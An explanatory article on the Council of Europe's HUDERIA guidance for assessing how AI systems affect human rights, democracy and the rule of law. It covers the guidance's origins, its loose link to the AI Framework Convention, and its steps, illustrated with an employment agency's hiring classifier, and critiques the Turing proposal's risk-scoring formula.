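# HUDERIA: the Council of Europe's method for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems

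## What HUDERIA is, where it came from and how it relates to the treaty

HUDERIA is guidance from the Council of Europe for working out how an artificial intelligence system could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and what to do about it. Public bodies and companies can use it at any point from a system's first design to its retirement. The name began as an abbreviation of "human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment".

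The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out the guidance in two parts. The HUDERIA Methodology describes an assessment in general terms and divides it into four elements: analysing the system and its context, consulting the people it may affect, assessing the possible harms, and planning how to prevent or remedy them. The HUDERIA Model supplies supporting lists and questions, so far only for the first element.

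The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is a separate organisation from the European Union. Its 46 member states include all 27 EU countries as well as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies. The Council drafts treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws that bind its members directly. The Committee of Ministers, where every member government has a seat, makes the organisation's decisions.

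In May 2024 that committee adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, whose full title adds "and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law". The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius (Agence Europe, *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*). HUDERIA and the treaty grew out of the same committees and share much of their vocabulary. The Secretariat once planned for HUDERIA to be something close to the treaty's official instruction manual, but the adopted guidance is much more loosely connected to the treaty.

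### The duty in Article 16

The treaty's rules on risk are in Chapter V, which consists of a single article. Under Article 16 of the text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, each party (a state or organisation that the treaty binds) must have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The article goes on to set minimum features for those measures:

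- They must take account of a system's context and intended use, and of how severe and how probable its impacts are.
- Where appropriate, they must consider the views of people with a stake in the matter, especially those whose rights the system may affect.
- They must apply repeatedly over the system's life, and include monitoring and written documentation.
- Where appropriate, they must require testing before first use and again after significant changes.

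Parties must also have measures that seek to ensure that harmful impacts are "adequately addressed". They must assess whether to ban or suspend any uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

These duties fall on governments. Article 16 does not itself require a hospital or a software firm to carry out an impact assessment, and a party has considerable freedom to decide who should. The Council of Europe (2024) notes in the Explanatory Report to the treaty that the phrase "adopt or maintain", which recurs throughout the text, lets a party rely on laws it already has. A party may assess risks through regulation, by sorting kinds of AI use into risk classes. It may instead assign the task to the organisations that build or run the systems, and may limit this to certain categories of system. Each party also decides which uses are "incompatible"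 with the treaty's values.

The treaty's scope also has gaps. It applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each party declares whether it will apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

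Article 16 is loose, but it legally binds each party once the treaty is in force. Each party must set up an independent mechanism to oversee compliance and report to the other parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The treaty has no court, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

HUDERIA imposes no such duties. The Methodology describes it as stand-alone guidance that has no legal effect, is not mandatory and does not serve as an "interpretative aid" for the treaty, meaning a text that a government or court consults to settle what a treaty's words require. The Explanatory Report offers no authoritative interpretation either, but it says it may help readers understand the provisions. The Methodology disclaims even that role. Following HUDERIA is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a government to comply with Article 16. Parties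 may use all or part of the guidance, adapt it or choose another method, provided that they meet the baseline in Chapter V.

HUDERIA and the treaty still overlap heavily in content. HUDERIA takes its definition of severity from the treaty, among other sources, and uses the treaty's phrase "graduated and differentiated", meaning that the effort should match the risk, as the heading for its approach. Someone who worked through all four elements would cover most of the features that Article 16 lists. But HUDERIA cannot supply the measure itself, which is the law or administrative rule by which a state makes sure that such work happens.

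### The Turing proposal and CAHAI's advice

Work on HUDERIA began in the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which the Council ran from 2019 to 2021 to explore a legal framework for AI. CAHAI's Policy Development Group commissioned the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, to turn an outline for an impact assessment into a working proposal. The institute submitted the proposal in September 2021 and published it in February 2022 as the *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI Systems* (HUDERAF).

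The Turing proposal had four parts. It opened with a preliminary context-based risk analysis, an early look at what could go wrong and how much further work the risks called for. A stakeholder engagement process came next, to identify the people with an interest in the system and bring them in. Then came the impact assessment proper, and only this part bore the name HUDERIA. (The name now covers the whole method, which makes the older documents confusing to read.)

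The last part was an assurance case, a type of structured argument from safety engineering. A team states a goal for its system, breaks the goal into specific claims and attaches evidence to each one. The team might claim that the system makes no more errors about one ethnic group than about another, and attach test results for each group. An outsider can then dispute the claim, the evidence, or whether the evidence supports the claim.

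The first three parts of the proposal remain as elements of HUDERIA, but the assurance case was dropped. The Secretariat's May 2022 outline of the method no longer included it and instead followed the impact assessment with a mitigation plan, which is now the fourth element. The adopted method also omits the proposal's numerical risk score. Losing the assurance case seems more serious, because it was the part of the proposal designed to persuade people outside the project team, and none of HUDERIA's four elements is an argument of that kind.

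CAHAI finalised its advice at a meeting that ended on 2 December 2021. In the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), it recommended a binding treaty alongside a non-binding model for impact assessment. It considered impact assessment part of the overall legal framework, but said the specific HUDERIA model for carrying it out "need not necessarily form a constituent part" of a binding instrument.

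CAHAI had a stricter scheme in mind than the one in the treaty. Every AI system would undergo an initial review. If the review found clear and objective signs of risk, the law could require a formal, extensive assessment. The treaty would provide a way to sort systems into classes such as low, high and unacceptable risk, and the assessment could move a system between classes. CAHAI also suggested public registers of the AI systems that public bodies use, which would include each system's HUDERIA result. The final treaty has the general duty to manage risk, but no common risk classes and no point at which a formal assessment becomes compulsory.

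CAHAI did not design the assessment to weigh a system's benefits against its harms. It left the question of whether a legitimate interest could justify an interference with rights to a later stage, under the usual legal tests of lawfulness, proportionality and necessity. CAHAI also expected human rights to be easier to assess than democracy or the rule of law, since states have clearly defined obligations on rights. It suggested using rights as a partial stand-in for the other two. For example, a system that hampers the right to free elections also hampers democracy. CAHAI warned that an assessment not aligned with a country's own regulators would impose unjustifiable costs. This worry about duplication recurs in the later drafts as a concern for compatibility with existing industry practice.

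### Into the appendix and out again

CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), was given the job of negotiating the treaty. Within months, in May 2022, its Secretariat prepared a more ambitious plan for the method. The Council of Europe's *Outline of HUDERIA Risk and Impact Assessment Methodology* (2022) placed the method in an appendix to the future treaty. The Secretariat explained that AI changes quickly, so the method would need regular revision, which it thought an appendix would make easier.

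An appendix would normally form part of the treaty, and the Secretariat worded the outline as a set of obligations. The first step would screen out systems that were unlikely to pose significant risks. The rest would go on to consultation and a full assessment, which the Secretariat described as essentially "an obligation to address" a set of questions. The treaty itself would require governments to supervise how organisations applied the method and to train regulators, AI providers and AI users.

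A fuller draft, which the Council of Europe Secretariat marked confidential and the civil liberties group Statewatch later published, kept the method in an annex. It let governments settle the details of the first step, provided they respected a common understanding of "significant levels of risk". Under that understanding, a system could pose such risks if it operated in one of a list of sectors and its outputs substantially informed laws and policies, or decisions affecting people's rights. The same applied to systems that influenced such decisions by doing cognitive work in place of humans. Every party would therefore have started from the same idea of which systems deserved scrutiny. Article 16 contains no equivalent, so parties can differ on which systems those are.

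The finished treaty has no such annex, but parts of the plan remain in the Explanatory Report. In 2022 the Secretariat had promised "clear, concrete and objective criteria" and a "uniform approach" to identifying and analysing risk. The Explanatory Report's commentary on Article 16 still gives a uniform approach as the provision's purpose and refers to a methodology with "concrete and objective criteria". A few lines later, it explains that parties may choose their own methodologies. The two statements are somewhat inconsistent, and the first probably comes from the older plan.

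The reasons for dropping the method from the treaty can only be inferred. One possible reason is that a separate document would be easier to revise. Under Article 28, an amendment to the treaty takes effect only after every party has accepted it, and changes to an appendix would have needed the same acceptance unless the negotiators had written a special procedure for them. Another possible reason is that a single compulsory method would have had to fit the legal systems of the eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The belief that national authorities know their own circumstances best cannot be the whole explanation, because the Secretariat stated the same belief in the 2022 document that proposed the appendix.

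The CAI's later terms of reference called for a non-binding method to support the treaty's implementation. The Methodology of November 2024 weakened that link by describing HUDERIA as stand-alone guidance, and in the Model the CAI added that HUDERIA is not a means of implementing the treaty. But on the back of the title page of the 2026 edition, the Council of Europe offers HUDERIA to the treaty's parties as a "flexible reference" that can support approaches in line with the treaty.

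### Adoption, and a treaty not yet in force

The CAI adopted the HUDERIA Methodology on 28 November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025. The CAI adopted the resources for its first element, context-based risk analysis (COBRA), on 5 November 2025, and the Committee of Ministers approved them on 25 February 2026. The ministers' approval gives the guidance political standing but does not make it binding.

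The Model is still incomplete. The COBRA resources are lettered A, B, C, E and F because the CAI considered a Resource D but left it out, without ruling out adding it later. The 2026 edition also lacks a planned section on roles and responsibilities, which another Council of Europe committee, the CDNET, was to develop and adopt during 2026.

The treaty has progressed more slowly than the guidance. The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania's signature on 15 June brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). Signing shows an intention to join, but the treaty's obligations bind a signatory only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. Article 30 requires five ratifications for entry into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states.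 Once this requirement is met, the treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed.

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's record *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed one ratification, the EU's, and no date of entry into force. Even with four more ratifications the next day, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, so as of December 2026 Article 16 does not bind anyone, including the EU. If the HUDERIA Methodology had been an appendix to the treaty, it would not be in effect yet either, but organisations have been able to use it since its adoption in 2024.

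The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs but not towards the three that must come from member states. No EU country has signed in its own name. A Council of Europe leaflet includes "all G7 members" among the signatories, which is right only if the EU's signature stands for France, Germany and Italy. Of the 19 member states outside the EU, 15 have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Unless other member states sign, the three ratifications must come from these 15.

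Signatories already differ in how far they will apply the treaty to the private sector. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty's obligations to private actors through its AI Act, and Norway has also chosen to apply the obligations to them. Ukraine has instead opted for "other appropriate measures". Switzerland was still working towards ratification in September 2026, when a conference in Zurich had the country's path to ratification on its agenda, according to the organisers' description in the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

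## Gathering the facts, consulting those affected and deciding how far to go

An organisation using HUDERIA normally begins with COBRA, the context-based risk analysis, and then considers stakeholder engagement, although the Council of Europe lets users change the order.

An example in the COBRA resources, under question A.3.2 on how many people a system could affect, helps illustrate the process. A regional employment agency uses a machine-learning classifier, a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones, to filter and prioritise applicants for short-term public-sector contracts. The agency serves about 10,000 applicants a year. The Council gives no further detail, so suppose that an outside firm built the classifier from ten years of the agency's placement records, and that the classifier shows a placement officer the 20 highest-ranked applicants for each vacancy.

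### Scoping the system

COBRA has four steps: preliminary scoping, analysis of risk factors, mapping of potential impacts, and triage. (The web page Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* counts three, because it leaves out the scoping.)

In the scoping step, the team sets out what the system is for, what its main components are, where it will operate and how much people intervene in what it does. It describes the data, including the training data, and notes any bias checks already run. Much of this may already be in the agency's business case or project charter. The team also makes a first list of the people who may affect the system or be affected by it, and a first outline of who is responsible for what. The Council recommends that the team include both technical and non-technical members where appropriate, with expertise in subjects such as human rights, data protection and software testing.

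The list should include the agency's applicants, the public bodies that take on the workers, and the placement officers, whose work will change. People who give up applying after several rejections are easier to miss because they no longer appear in the agency's records. Responsibilities are harder to map. The supplier knows how the classifier works and the agency knows how its officers use it, so neither could complete COBRA well alone.

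### Thirty-four questions about risk

In HUDERIA, a risk factor is a feature of a system or its setting that is associated with a higher chance of harm, whether or not it causes the harm. COBRA Resources A, B and C list 34 questions about risk factors, each with a short explanation and some with an example. Teams can adapt the questions.

Resource A has ten questions on the application context, which covers the sector, the applicable law, the system's reach and any history of discrimination. Question A.1.2 is whether the system performs a high-impact function, even outside a high-impact sector, and the agency should answer yes. The Council of Europe's example is a civil service recruitment tool, which is not safety-critical but could harm people in vulnerable situations.

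Question A.3.2 is less helpful. The Council labels the agency's 10,000 applicants a year "moderate", compared with "large" for a health insurer's system covering about 1.2 million people. It gives no boundaries between the labels, and the labels have no consequences. The "small" example is a chatbot for survivors of domestic violence, but the Council gives the number of employees at the charity that runs it (60) and omits the number of survivors, which matters more.

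Question A.4.1 covers patterns of unfair treatment in the sector or the training data, and how likely the system is to repeat them. Suppose the agency's officers used to pass over applicants with long gaps in their work history. A classifier trained on those choices would probably learn to do the same. It would then disadvantage carers and people who had been ill, even if it had no data on sex or health.

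Resource B, the longest of the three, has 16 questions about design and development. Question B.5.1 is about whether the data are accurate, complete and representative enough for the purpose, and how the team checked. The agency's placement records may show how well the people it placed performed, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. The records alone therefore cannot show which past rejections were mistakes, and more data of the same kind would not fill that gap.

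Another question in Resource B, B.6.5, concerns the choice of performance measures. If 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants were suitable, a classifier that rejected everyone would be right 90% of the time. The agency therefore needs to know how many suitable applicants the system misses, and whether it misses more of them in some groups than in others.

Resource C has eight questions about deployment, including some on staff training and the risk of misuse. Under C.7.1, the team considers how directly the system takes or informs decisions. The officer chooses from the 20 highest-ranked names, so the classifier has in effect already decided the outcome for everyone ranked lower. The agency could still truthfully answer that an officer makes every selection. In its explanation of C.5.1, the Council warns of such "illusory" oversight, in which a person nominally supervises a task that the system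 largely performs.

The team needs the supplier to answer most of the questions in Resource B, and the supplier may refuse. The Council does not explain how to treat unanswered questions. It would be sensible to count a missing answer as a risk in itself, because the agency would be relying on a system it could not check.

### From risk factors to possible harms

Mapping uses the two remaining resources to turn these answers into a list of specific harms and the people who would suffer them. Resource F divides six broad sectors into 35 domains and matches each domain with areas of concern. Resource E describes the 17 areas, with examples of AI-related risks and references to human rights treaties. A team can find its domain in F and then read the matching entries in E.

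Resource F lists six areas for employment in public administration: physical and mental integrity, privacy, equality, peaceful assembly and association, labour, and health and social protection. Its separate entry for private-sector employment also includes privacy, equality and labour, but replaces the other three with education and physical liberty. The Council does not explain the difference. A private agency that fills public posts could reasonably use either entry, but would do best to combine them.

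The entry on equality in Resource E lists 17 characteristics that the law may protect, among them parental status, health and "status related to employment". The last could matter for an agency whose applicants are often out of work. The entry on labour mentions biased, opaque or unfair hiring practices.

The team then describes each possible impact and how it differs between groups. The agency might note that the ranking places people with gaps in their work history lower, and that carers and people recovering from illness are likely to be hurt most. It might also note that applicants cannot find out why they ranked low, and so cannot challenge the result. The team should include benefits as well, because a system can discriminate in whom it helps, for example if the classifier helped only recent graduates find work faster. Mapping ends with a first estimate of how severe and how probable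 each harm is, which the third element of HUDERIA develops in detail.

It is unclear what the omitted Resource D would have added to this process. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) already skipped D in its account of COBRA, which referred to Resources A, B, C, E and F before the CAI had adopted them. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025) on the session where the CAI adopted them does not mention D.

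### Whether to use AI at all

The fourth step, triage, combines two decisions: whether to go ahead with the system, and how much further assessment it needs. For the first, the Council of Europe supplies a set of "zero questions", which in shortened form are:

- Does AI suit the problem, or would existing methods serve better once the team counts the risk that AI adds?
- How far will the system meet the needs of the organisation deploying it?
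- How fairly will its impacts fall on different groups?
- Are the available data good and representative enough for it to work safely and avoid harmful bias?
- Does the organisation have the people and resources to run it properly and reduce its risks?
- How might someone misuse it, or use it beyond its intended purpose?

The first of these is the hardest for the agency. If its problem is that officers cannot read 10,000 applications, it could publish a points scheme, or check basic qualifications and draw lots among those who pass. A lottery is crude, but it would not reproduce the officers' old preferences. The classifier has to be better than these alternatives, not just better than leaving applications unread. But question B.1.1 also covers the consequences of not using AI, and applicants who lose a contract because the agency took weeks to reply are harmed too.

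The zero questions come late in the process, despite their name. By the time a team reaches them, the agency may have paid for the classifier and be reluctant to use a lottery instead. The Council allows teams to change the order, so a team could usefully ask the first zero question before buying anything.

The zero questions are meant to help a team judge whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks. This departs from CAHAI's 2021 advice, which kept benefits out of the assessment. Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable when the same people receive the benefits and bear the risks. In the agency's case, much of the benefit is saved staff time, while rejected applicants bear most of the risk. The question about fairness between groups only partly addresses this imbalance. But besides the balance of benefits and risks, the Council also gives incompatibility with human rights as a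 ground for refusing a system.

### Stopping, abandoning or continuing

Triage can end in three ways. If the team finds that the system is unlikely to affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, or that any impact would be insignificant, the system can go ahead without the rest of the assessment. If the team concludes that the system is incompatible with those values, it can abandon the system. If the team finds serious potential impacts, it continues the assessment and decides how much consultation and further analysis they justify.

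The Council of Europe sets no threshold between these results. It lets public authorities or the project team choose how to decide, and they may use scores, scenarios, fixed limits or qualitative judgement.

This is sensible because the same guidance has to serve a small charity and a national insurer, under many different legal systems. A threshold based on the number of people affected would miss a system that severely harmed a few, and one based on sector would include a hospital's system for booking meeting rooms. A long list of compulsory triggers could also defeat the stated aim of triage, which is to avoid burdening systems that pose little or no risk.

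But organisations have the most freedom where they have the most reason to misuse it. The agency could argue that the contracts are short, that an officer makes the final choice and that the classifier's reach is only "moderate", and conclude that the impacts are insignificant. That would misread the evidence, since the classifier affects access to paid work and may repeat past discrimination, but it would not break any rule in HUDERIA. The agency would also normally reach this conclusion before consulting any applicants, because engagement comes after triage. COBRA does not call for the team to publish its reasons for stopping.

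The Turing proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), left less room for this. It divided risk factors into prohibitive, major and moderate ones. Once a team had answered the questions, simple conditional rules would generate a report that gave the system a provisional risk level and directed the team to specific actions for each risk factor identified. CAHAI's original outline called for pre-emptive measures where a system posed high risks that nobody could mitigate.

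The Council of Europe's *Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment of AI systems* (2021), a working-group draft from March of the same year, said more bluntly that if an assessment found a high risk that no one could mitigate immediately, no public or private body should develop or use the system until effective safeguards existed. The draft also suggested a preliminary check to spare low-risk systems a full assessment. The adopted method kept this check in a definite form. It also allows an organisation to refuse a system, but no particular finding obliges it to.

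Fixed classes have weaknesses too. A team that wants to avoid a "major" factor can slant its answers, and rules written in 2021 will misclassify some later systems. But an outsider who sees the answers can check whether the result follows from them. Under the adopted method, two agencies could follow the guidance, give identical answers and still make opposite decisions.

The discretion suits international guidance, but it is too wide for an organisation assessing its own product when nobody checks its work. The Methodology lets authorities set their own thresholds, so a government could require a full assessment of any system that ranks people for public jobs. If there is no such rule, the agency could adopt one itself, preferably before it has seen the answers for a system it wants to use.

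### Consulting the people affected

If the agency continues, stakeholder engagement comes next, although the Council of Europe only invites users to consider it. The Council describes five steps and calls them illustrative.

The first is stakeholder analysis, in which the team compares the interests, rights and vulnerabilities of different groups and judges how much weight each should have. The Council draws attention to people at disproportionate risk, people who are especially vulnerable to harm and people with little influence over the system. An unemployed applicant caring for a sick parent may fit all three descriptions. The public bodies that hire through the agency probably fit none, and the agency is likely to listen to them already.

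Team members then carry out a "positionality reflection", examining how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. They consider how far their personal characteristics, education, work history and institution give them power or put them at a disadvantage, and how this affects their ability to identify who is at risk and what harms those people face. If everyone on the agency's team has a degree and a permanent job, they may dismiss a six-week contract as trivial when an applicant needs it to pay the rent. They may also read a gap in a work history as a warning sign without asking what caused it.

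A team can discover through reflection that it lacks a viewpoint, but it cannot gain that viewpoint the same way. It can also easily treat reflection as a formality, since it is examining itself. The Council suggests that teams consider bringing in outsiders, such as specialists in human rights law, depending on the risks COBRA has revealed.

The third step is to set objectives, so that everyone understands why the consultation is happening. The agency might want to learn which parts of an application cause classification errors, or whether applicants would accept an automated ranking at all. If the agency has already signed the contract with the supplier, inviting applicants to debate the purchase would be dishonest.

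Teams then choose how to consult people, and the Council tells them to take account of time, money, participants' needs and the difficulty of reaching isolated people. An online survey would miss applicants without reliable internet access. The agency could interview some applicants by telephone, hold sessions in its offices and ask trade unions or disability groups to help. The Council's criteria for a good process include accessibility, sharing information that people can understand and, where appropriate, publishing the findings.

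One of these criteria has become weaker. In the 2024 text, the Council of Europe wanted participants to have enough information about the AI system to understand its implications fully. The 2026 edition refers only to "information about the understanding of potential implications and human rights impacts". The garbled phrasing suggests an editing slip, but the newer edition no longer contains a clear expectation that the agency explain its classifier to the people it consults.

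The fifth step is to carry out and document the consultation. Leslie and colleagues proposed a more demanding final step, in which the people whose rights were at stake would help revisit the earlier work and report on it. They saw engagement partly as a way to keep the preliminary risk analysis accurate. In the adopted method, what people say is used in the next element. If triage has already ended the assessment, that element never takes place, and a mistaken decision to stop may go unnoticed.

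Skipping engagement saves time and may spare applicants a token exercise, but the team loses information it cannot easily get elsewhere. For example, the agency's data can show that applicants with gaps in their work history rank low, but applicants can explain that the online form has no field for unpaid care, which the agency could easily fix. They can also correct the team's view of how serious a harm is, because they know what happens to them after a rejection. The agency would also miss the Methodology's suggestion that users publish their findings, which appears only among the criteria for engagement.

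### The missing guidance

Detailed guidance on these steps has been delayed. In 2024 the Council of Europe expected the CAI to adopt a set of engagement resources in 2025, with questions for judging which stakeholders matter most and examples of consultation methods. The 2026 edition gives the new date as 2026 and assigns the task to the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which has taken over the CAI's work.

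The CDNET discussed a draft at its first meeting in April 2026. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), some members wanted more on what distinguishes AI, and there were calls for more attention to people indirectly affected by a system. Members also suggested using stakeholders' feedback at every stage, which would bring the method closer to the Turing proposal. The committee asked for a revised draft and decided to examine it in writing.

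The guidance on roles and responsibilities was at an earlier stage. In April, members had only a discussion paper, and they asked for a full draft that they could adopt at their next meeting, on 21–23 October 2026. This guidance could help the employment agency settle which COBRA questions the supplier should answer. The CDNET also began work on procurement guidelines, which could help an agency demand those answers before it buys. It postponed work on templates for documenting an assessment.

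It is uncertain whether the October meeting adopted the guidance on roles, or whether members have approved the engagement resources in writing. The Council of Europe web page on HUDERIA describes only the Methodology and the COBRA resources. This is weak evidence that nothing new has appeared, because the page still describes the CAI as planning to develop the Model in 2025. The Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* lists the CDNET's next full meeting for 6–8 April 2027.

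## Grading the harms, planning the response and reviewing it

An agency that continues past triage moves on to the risk and impact assessment, the third element of HUDERIA. Its team first works out how each harm could happen and looks for harms it missed earlier. It then judges how severe and how likely each harm is.

In the first step, the employment agency might expand "the classifier may disadvantage carers" into a sequence of events. A woman leaves work for two years to look after her father. Because of this gap in her work history, the classifier ranks her 35th, and the officer sees only the first 20 names. She gets no contract, her gap grows, and she ranks lower the next time. If the supplier later retrains the classifier on newer placement records, her rejection becomes part of the training data and may reinforce the pattern. The agency could intervene at several points in this sequence,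 and it needs to identify them before it can plan a response.

### Scale, scope, reversibility and probability

The second step uses four variables. Scale, scope and reversibility together make up severity, and probability is the fourth.

Scale is the seriousness of the harm. The Council of Europe asks who would suffer the gravest impact, and whether some people have characteristics that would make them suffer more than others. A single grade for all rejected applicants would not distinguish those who need the contract to pay rent from those with savings.

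Scope covers the number of people affected, the proportion of a group that the harm reaches (exposure), and how long the effects last. Suppose 600 of the agency's 10,000 applicants are carers and the classifier wrongly pushes 450 of them down the list. That is 4.5% of all applicants but 75% of the carers. Teams also consider cumulative effects, including those of similar systems elsewhere. If private agencies in the region buy the same classifier, a carer rejected by one agency will probably do no better at the next.

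Reversibility is how far people can return to their previous situation, or an equivalent one, and how much effort that takes. The agency could offer a wrongly rejected applicant the next similar contract, but it could do much less for someone who had lost a home or stopped looking for work.

Probability is the likelihood that the harm will occur. The Council gives no list of questions for assessing it, but says that the level generally depends on the "kind, quantity and quality" of information that the risk is likely to materialise. This is a weakness, because a team that had not looked for evidence would have little such information and could wrongly conclude that the harm was improbable.

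The agency therefore needs evidence of how likely the harm is. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, recommends estimating likelihood from comparable cases and from simulations. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes one comparable case, a 2018 scheme in which Austria's public employment service rated people's job prospects with weights derived from historical data and gave women lower chances than men. For a simulation, the agency could run old applications through the classifier twice, changing only the gap in the work history, and count how many applicants drop out of the top 20.

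The Council does not define levels for the four variables, and it lets users decide whether and how to combine them. They may use a formula, a matrix (a grid with severity along one side and probability along the other) or written rules. For human rights, the Council suggests that whatever method they choose should account for grave harms to a few people as well as milder harms to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it draws attention to widespread and lasting effects on institutions. Mantelero doubts that anyone can measure effects on democracy this way, because it is hard to define a benchmark for how democratic a society is.

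More guidance on grading seems unlikely soon. The Council of Europe's CDNET discussed further components of the HUDERIA Model in April 2026, but none of them is devoted to grading or mitigation.

### The risk index number

The Turing proposal did contain a formula. Leslie and colleagues gave each potential harm a risk index number:

risk index number = gravity + people affected + likelihood

Teams grade the gravity of a harm from 1 (moderate or minor) to 4 (catastrophic), assuming the worst case. They grade its likelihood from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely). The score for the number of people affected is 0.5 for up to 10,000, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more than that. Teams add the three scores, and a total of up to 5 is low risk, 5.5 to 6 is moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 is high, and 8 or more is very high.

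The scores below are only an illustration, since neither the Council nor Leslie and colleagues graded the agency's classifier. The grades for discrimination, gravity 3 and likelihood 2, come from the proposal's sample output. The scores also assume that nobody applies twice.

| Period counted | Applicants | Risk index number | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 10,000 | 3 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5 | Moderate |
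| Five years | 50,000 | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | Moderate |
| Eleven years | 110,000 | 3 + 1.5 + 2 = 6.5 | High |

The classifier is the same in every row. Leslie and colleagues wanted teams to count everyone affected "over time" once the system had fully scaled up, which favours a longer period. But they did not fix its length, so an agency could count a single year to avoid the stricter recommendations for high-level risks. At the moderate level, the agency could concentrate on specific risks after consulting experts and stakeholders, while at the high level the proposal recommends full diligence in managing risks and comprehensive engagement, such as a partnership with the people affected. A system that could affect more than 100,000 people over ten years or longer should also have an oversight board on which those people are represented.

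The gravity grade is just as open to argument. Level 3 is for "significant and enduring" damage to people's dignity, autonomy or integrity, and level 2 is for temporary damage. If the agency reasoned that losing a six-week contract is temporary damage, its one-year score would fall to 4.5, which is low.

Leslie and colleagues put one of their own examples in the wrong risk band. To show that they had treated borderline cases cautiously, they wrote that a serious harm that is likely and affects at most 10,000 people is "high risk". But its score is 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate in their table, so the formula is less cautious in this case than they believed.

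### Why they added the scores

Risk analysts commonly multiply the size of a loss by its probability. Leslie and colleagues added scores instead, reasoning that their scales are roughly logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the underlying quantity by some factor. For example, the upper limits for the number of people affected rise tenfold with each step. Adding scores on such scales is equivalent to multiplying the quantities themselves, because log(severity × probability) = log(severity) + log(probability).

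This is a reason to add the scores, but it does not support the weights. A tenfold increase in people adds only 0.5 to the score, so a likelihood step worth 1 would have to stand for a hundredfold increase in probability. If "very likely" meant near certainty, "likely" would then mean about one chance in a hundred, but the proposal defines it as "probable". Leslie and colleagues deliberately gave numbers of people half weight because they considered gravity and likelihood essential and numbers supplementary. That is a defensible moral judgement, since it stops a grave harm to a few people from looking trivial.

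The formula also leaves out reversibility. Leslie and colleagues postponed it to the full assessment, when affected people would take part, because assessors need to know a person's circumstances to judge whether that person can recover from a harm. The adopted method includes reversibility in COBRA's first estimate as well. This is safer, because assessors can end the assessment at triage, before any consultation.

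### Objections to scoring

Krisper, an engineer at Graz University of Technology, wrote about risk matrices in general and wants organisations to stop using them. His basic objection is that their scales are ordinal, which means they only rank things. A runner who finishes second is ahead of one who finishes third, but the sum of their positions means nothing. Similarly, "critical" plus "possible" means nothing until someone assigns numbers to the words, and the choice of numbers is arbitrary.

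Krisper also objects to sharp thresholds and wide categories, and the risk index number has both. If the agency had 100,001 applicants instead of 100,000, its score would rise from 6 to 6.5, which changes the risk from moderate to high. The categories are wide enough that a system affecting 12 people gets the same score for scope as one affecting 10,000.

A matrix can even rank two risks in the wrong order. In an example Krisper takes from work by Anthony Cox and colleagues, one ounce of fuel spills five times an hour in one place, and ten pounds leak once a week in another. A US military matrix would rate the first risk as medium and the second as high, although the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. The risk index number can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose one system has a 40% chance of harming 95,000 people and another has a 30% chance of harming 105,000. If the harm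 is equally grave and the team calls both chances "possible", the second system scores half a point more, although it would be expected to harm fewer people (31,500 against 38,000).

Krisper would replace the categories with estimated quantities and probability distributions. This could work for some of the agency's questions, such as how many carers lose contracts each year, but it is much harder to see what unit would measure humiliation. Leslie and colleagues, who had cited Krisper's paper, replied that human rights risks cannot be reduced to a quantified comparison of costs and benefits. They also said that they had stress-tested the bands, and that the score was provisional and could be corrected by later consultation. Under their proposal, experts and stakeholders would be asked whether they agreed with the score even when it was low.

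The reply is good if an organisation uses the score only to decide how much further work to do. It does not make the thresholds less arbitrary, and it fails if the organisation uses the score without the consultation.

Mantelero accepts ordered levels such as low, medium and high, but objects to how the proposal used them. Severity can contribute up to 6 points and likelihood only 4. Leslie and colleagues justified the extra weight by citing UN guidance that severity is the "predominant factor", but did not explain the ratio. The gravity scale also ties seriousness to duration, making a "critical" harm always enduring and a "serious" one always temporary. But a serious harm can be irreversible, for example if an applicant misses the last contract available before retirement. Mantelero also criticises the use of absolute numbers of people, because the 450 carers in the agency's case would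 score 0.5 whether they were 5% of all carers or 75%.

He adds that a low impact on one right must never offset a high impact on another. The proposal largely meets this condition, because it scores each harm separately and bases its general recommendations on the highest score. According to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, has since set out a method for EU-funded researchers with four levels for each right and no numerical scores.

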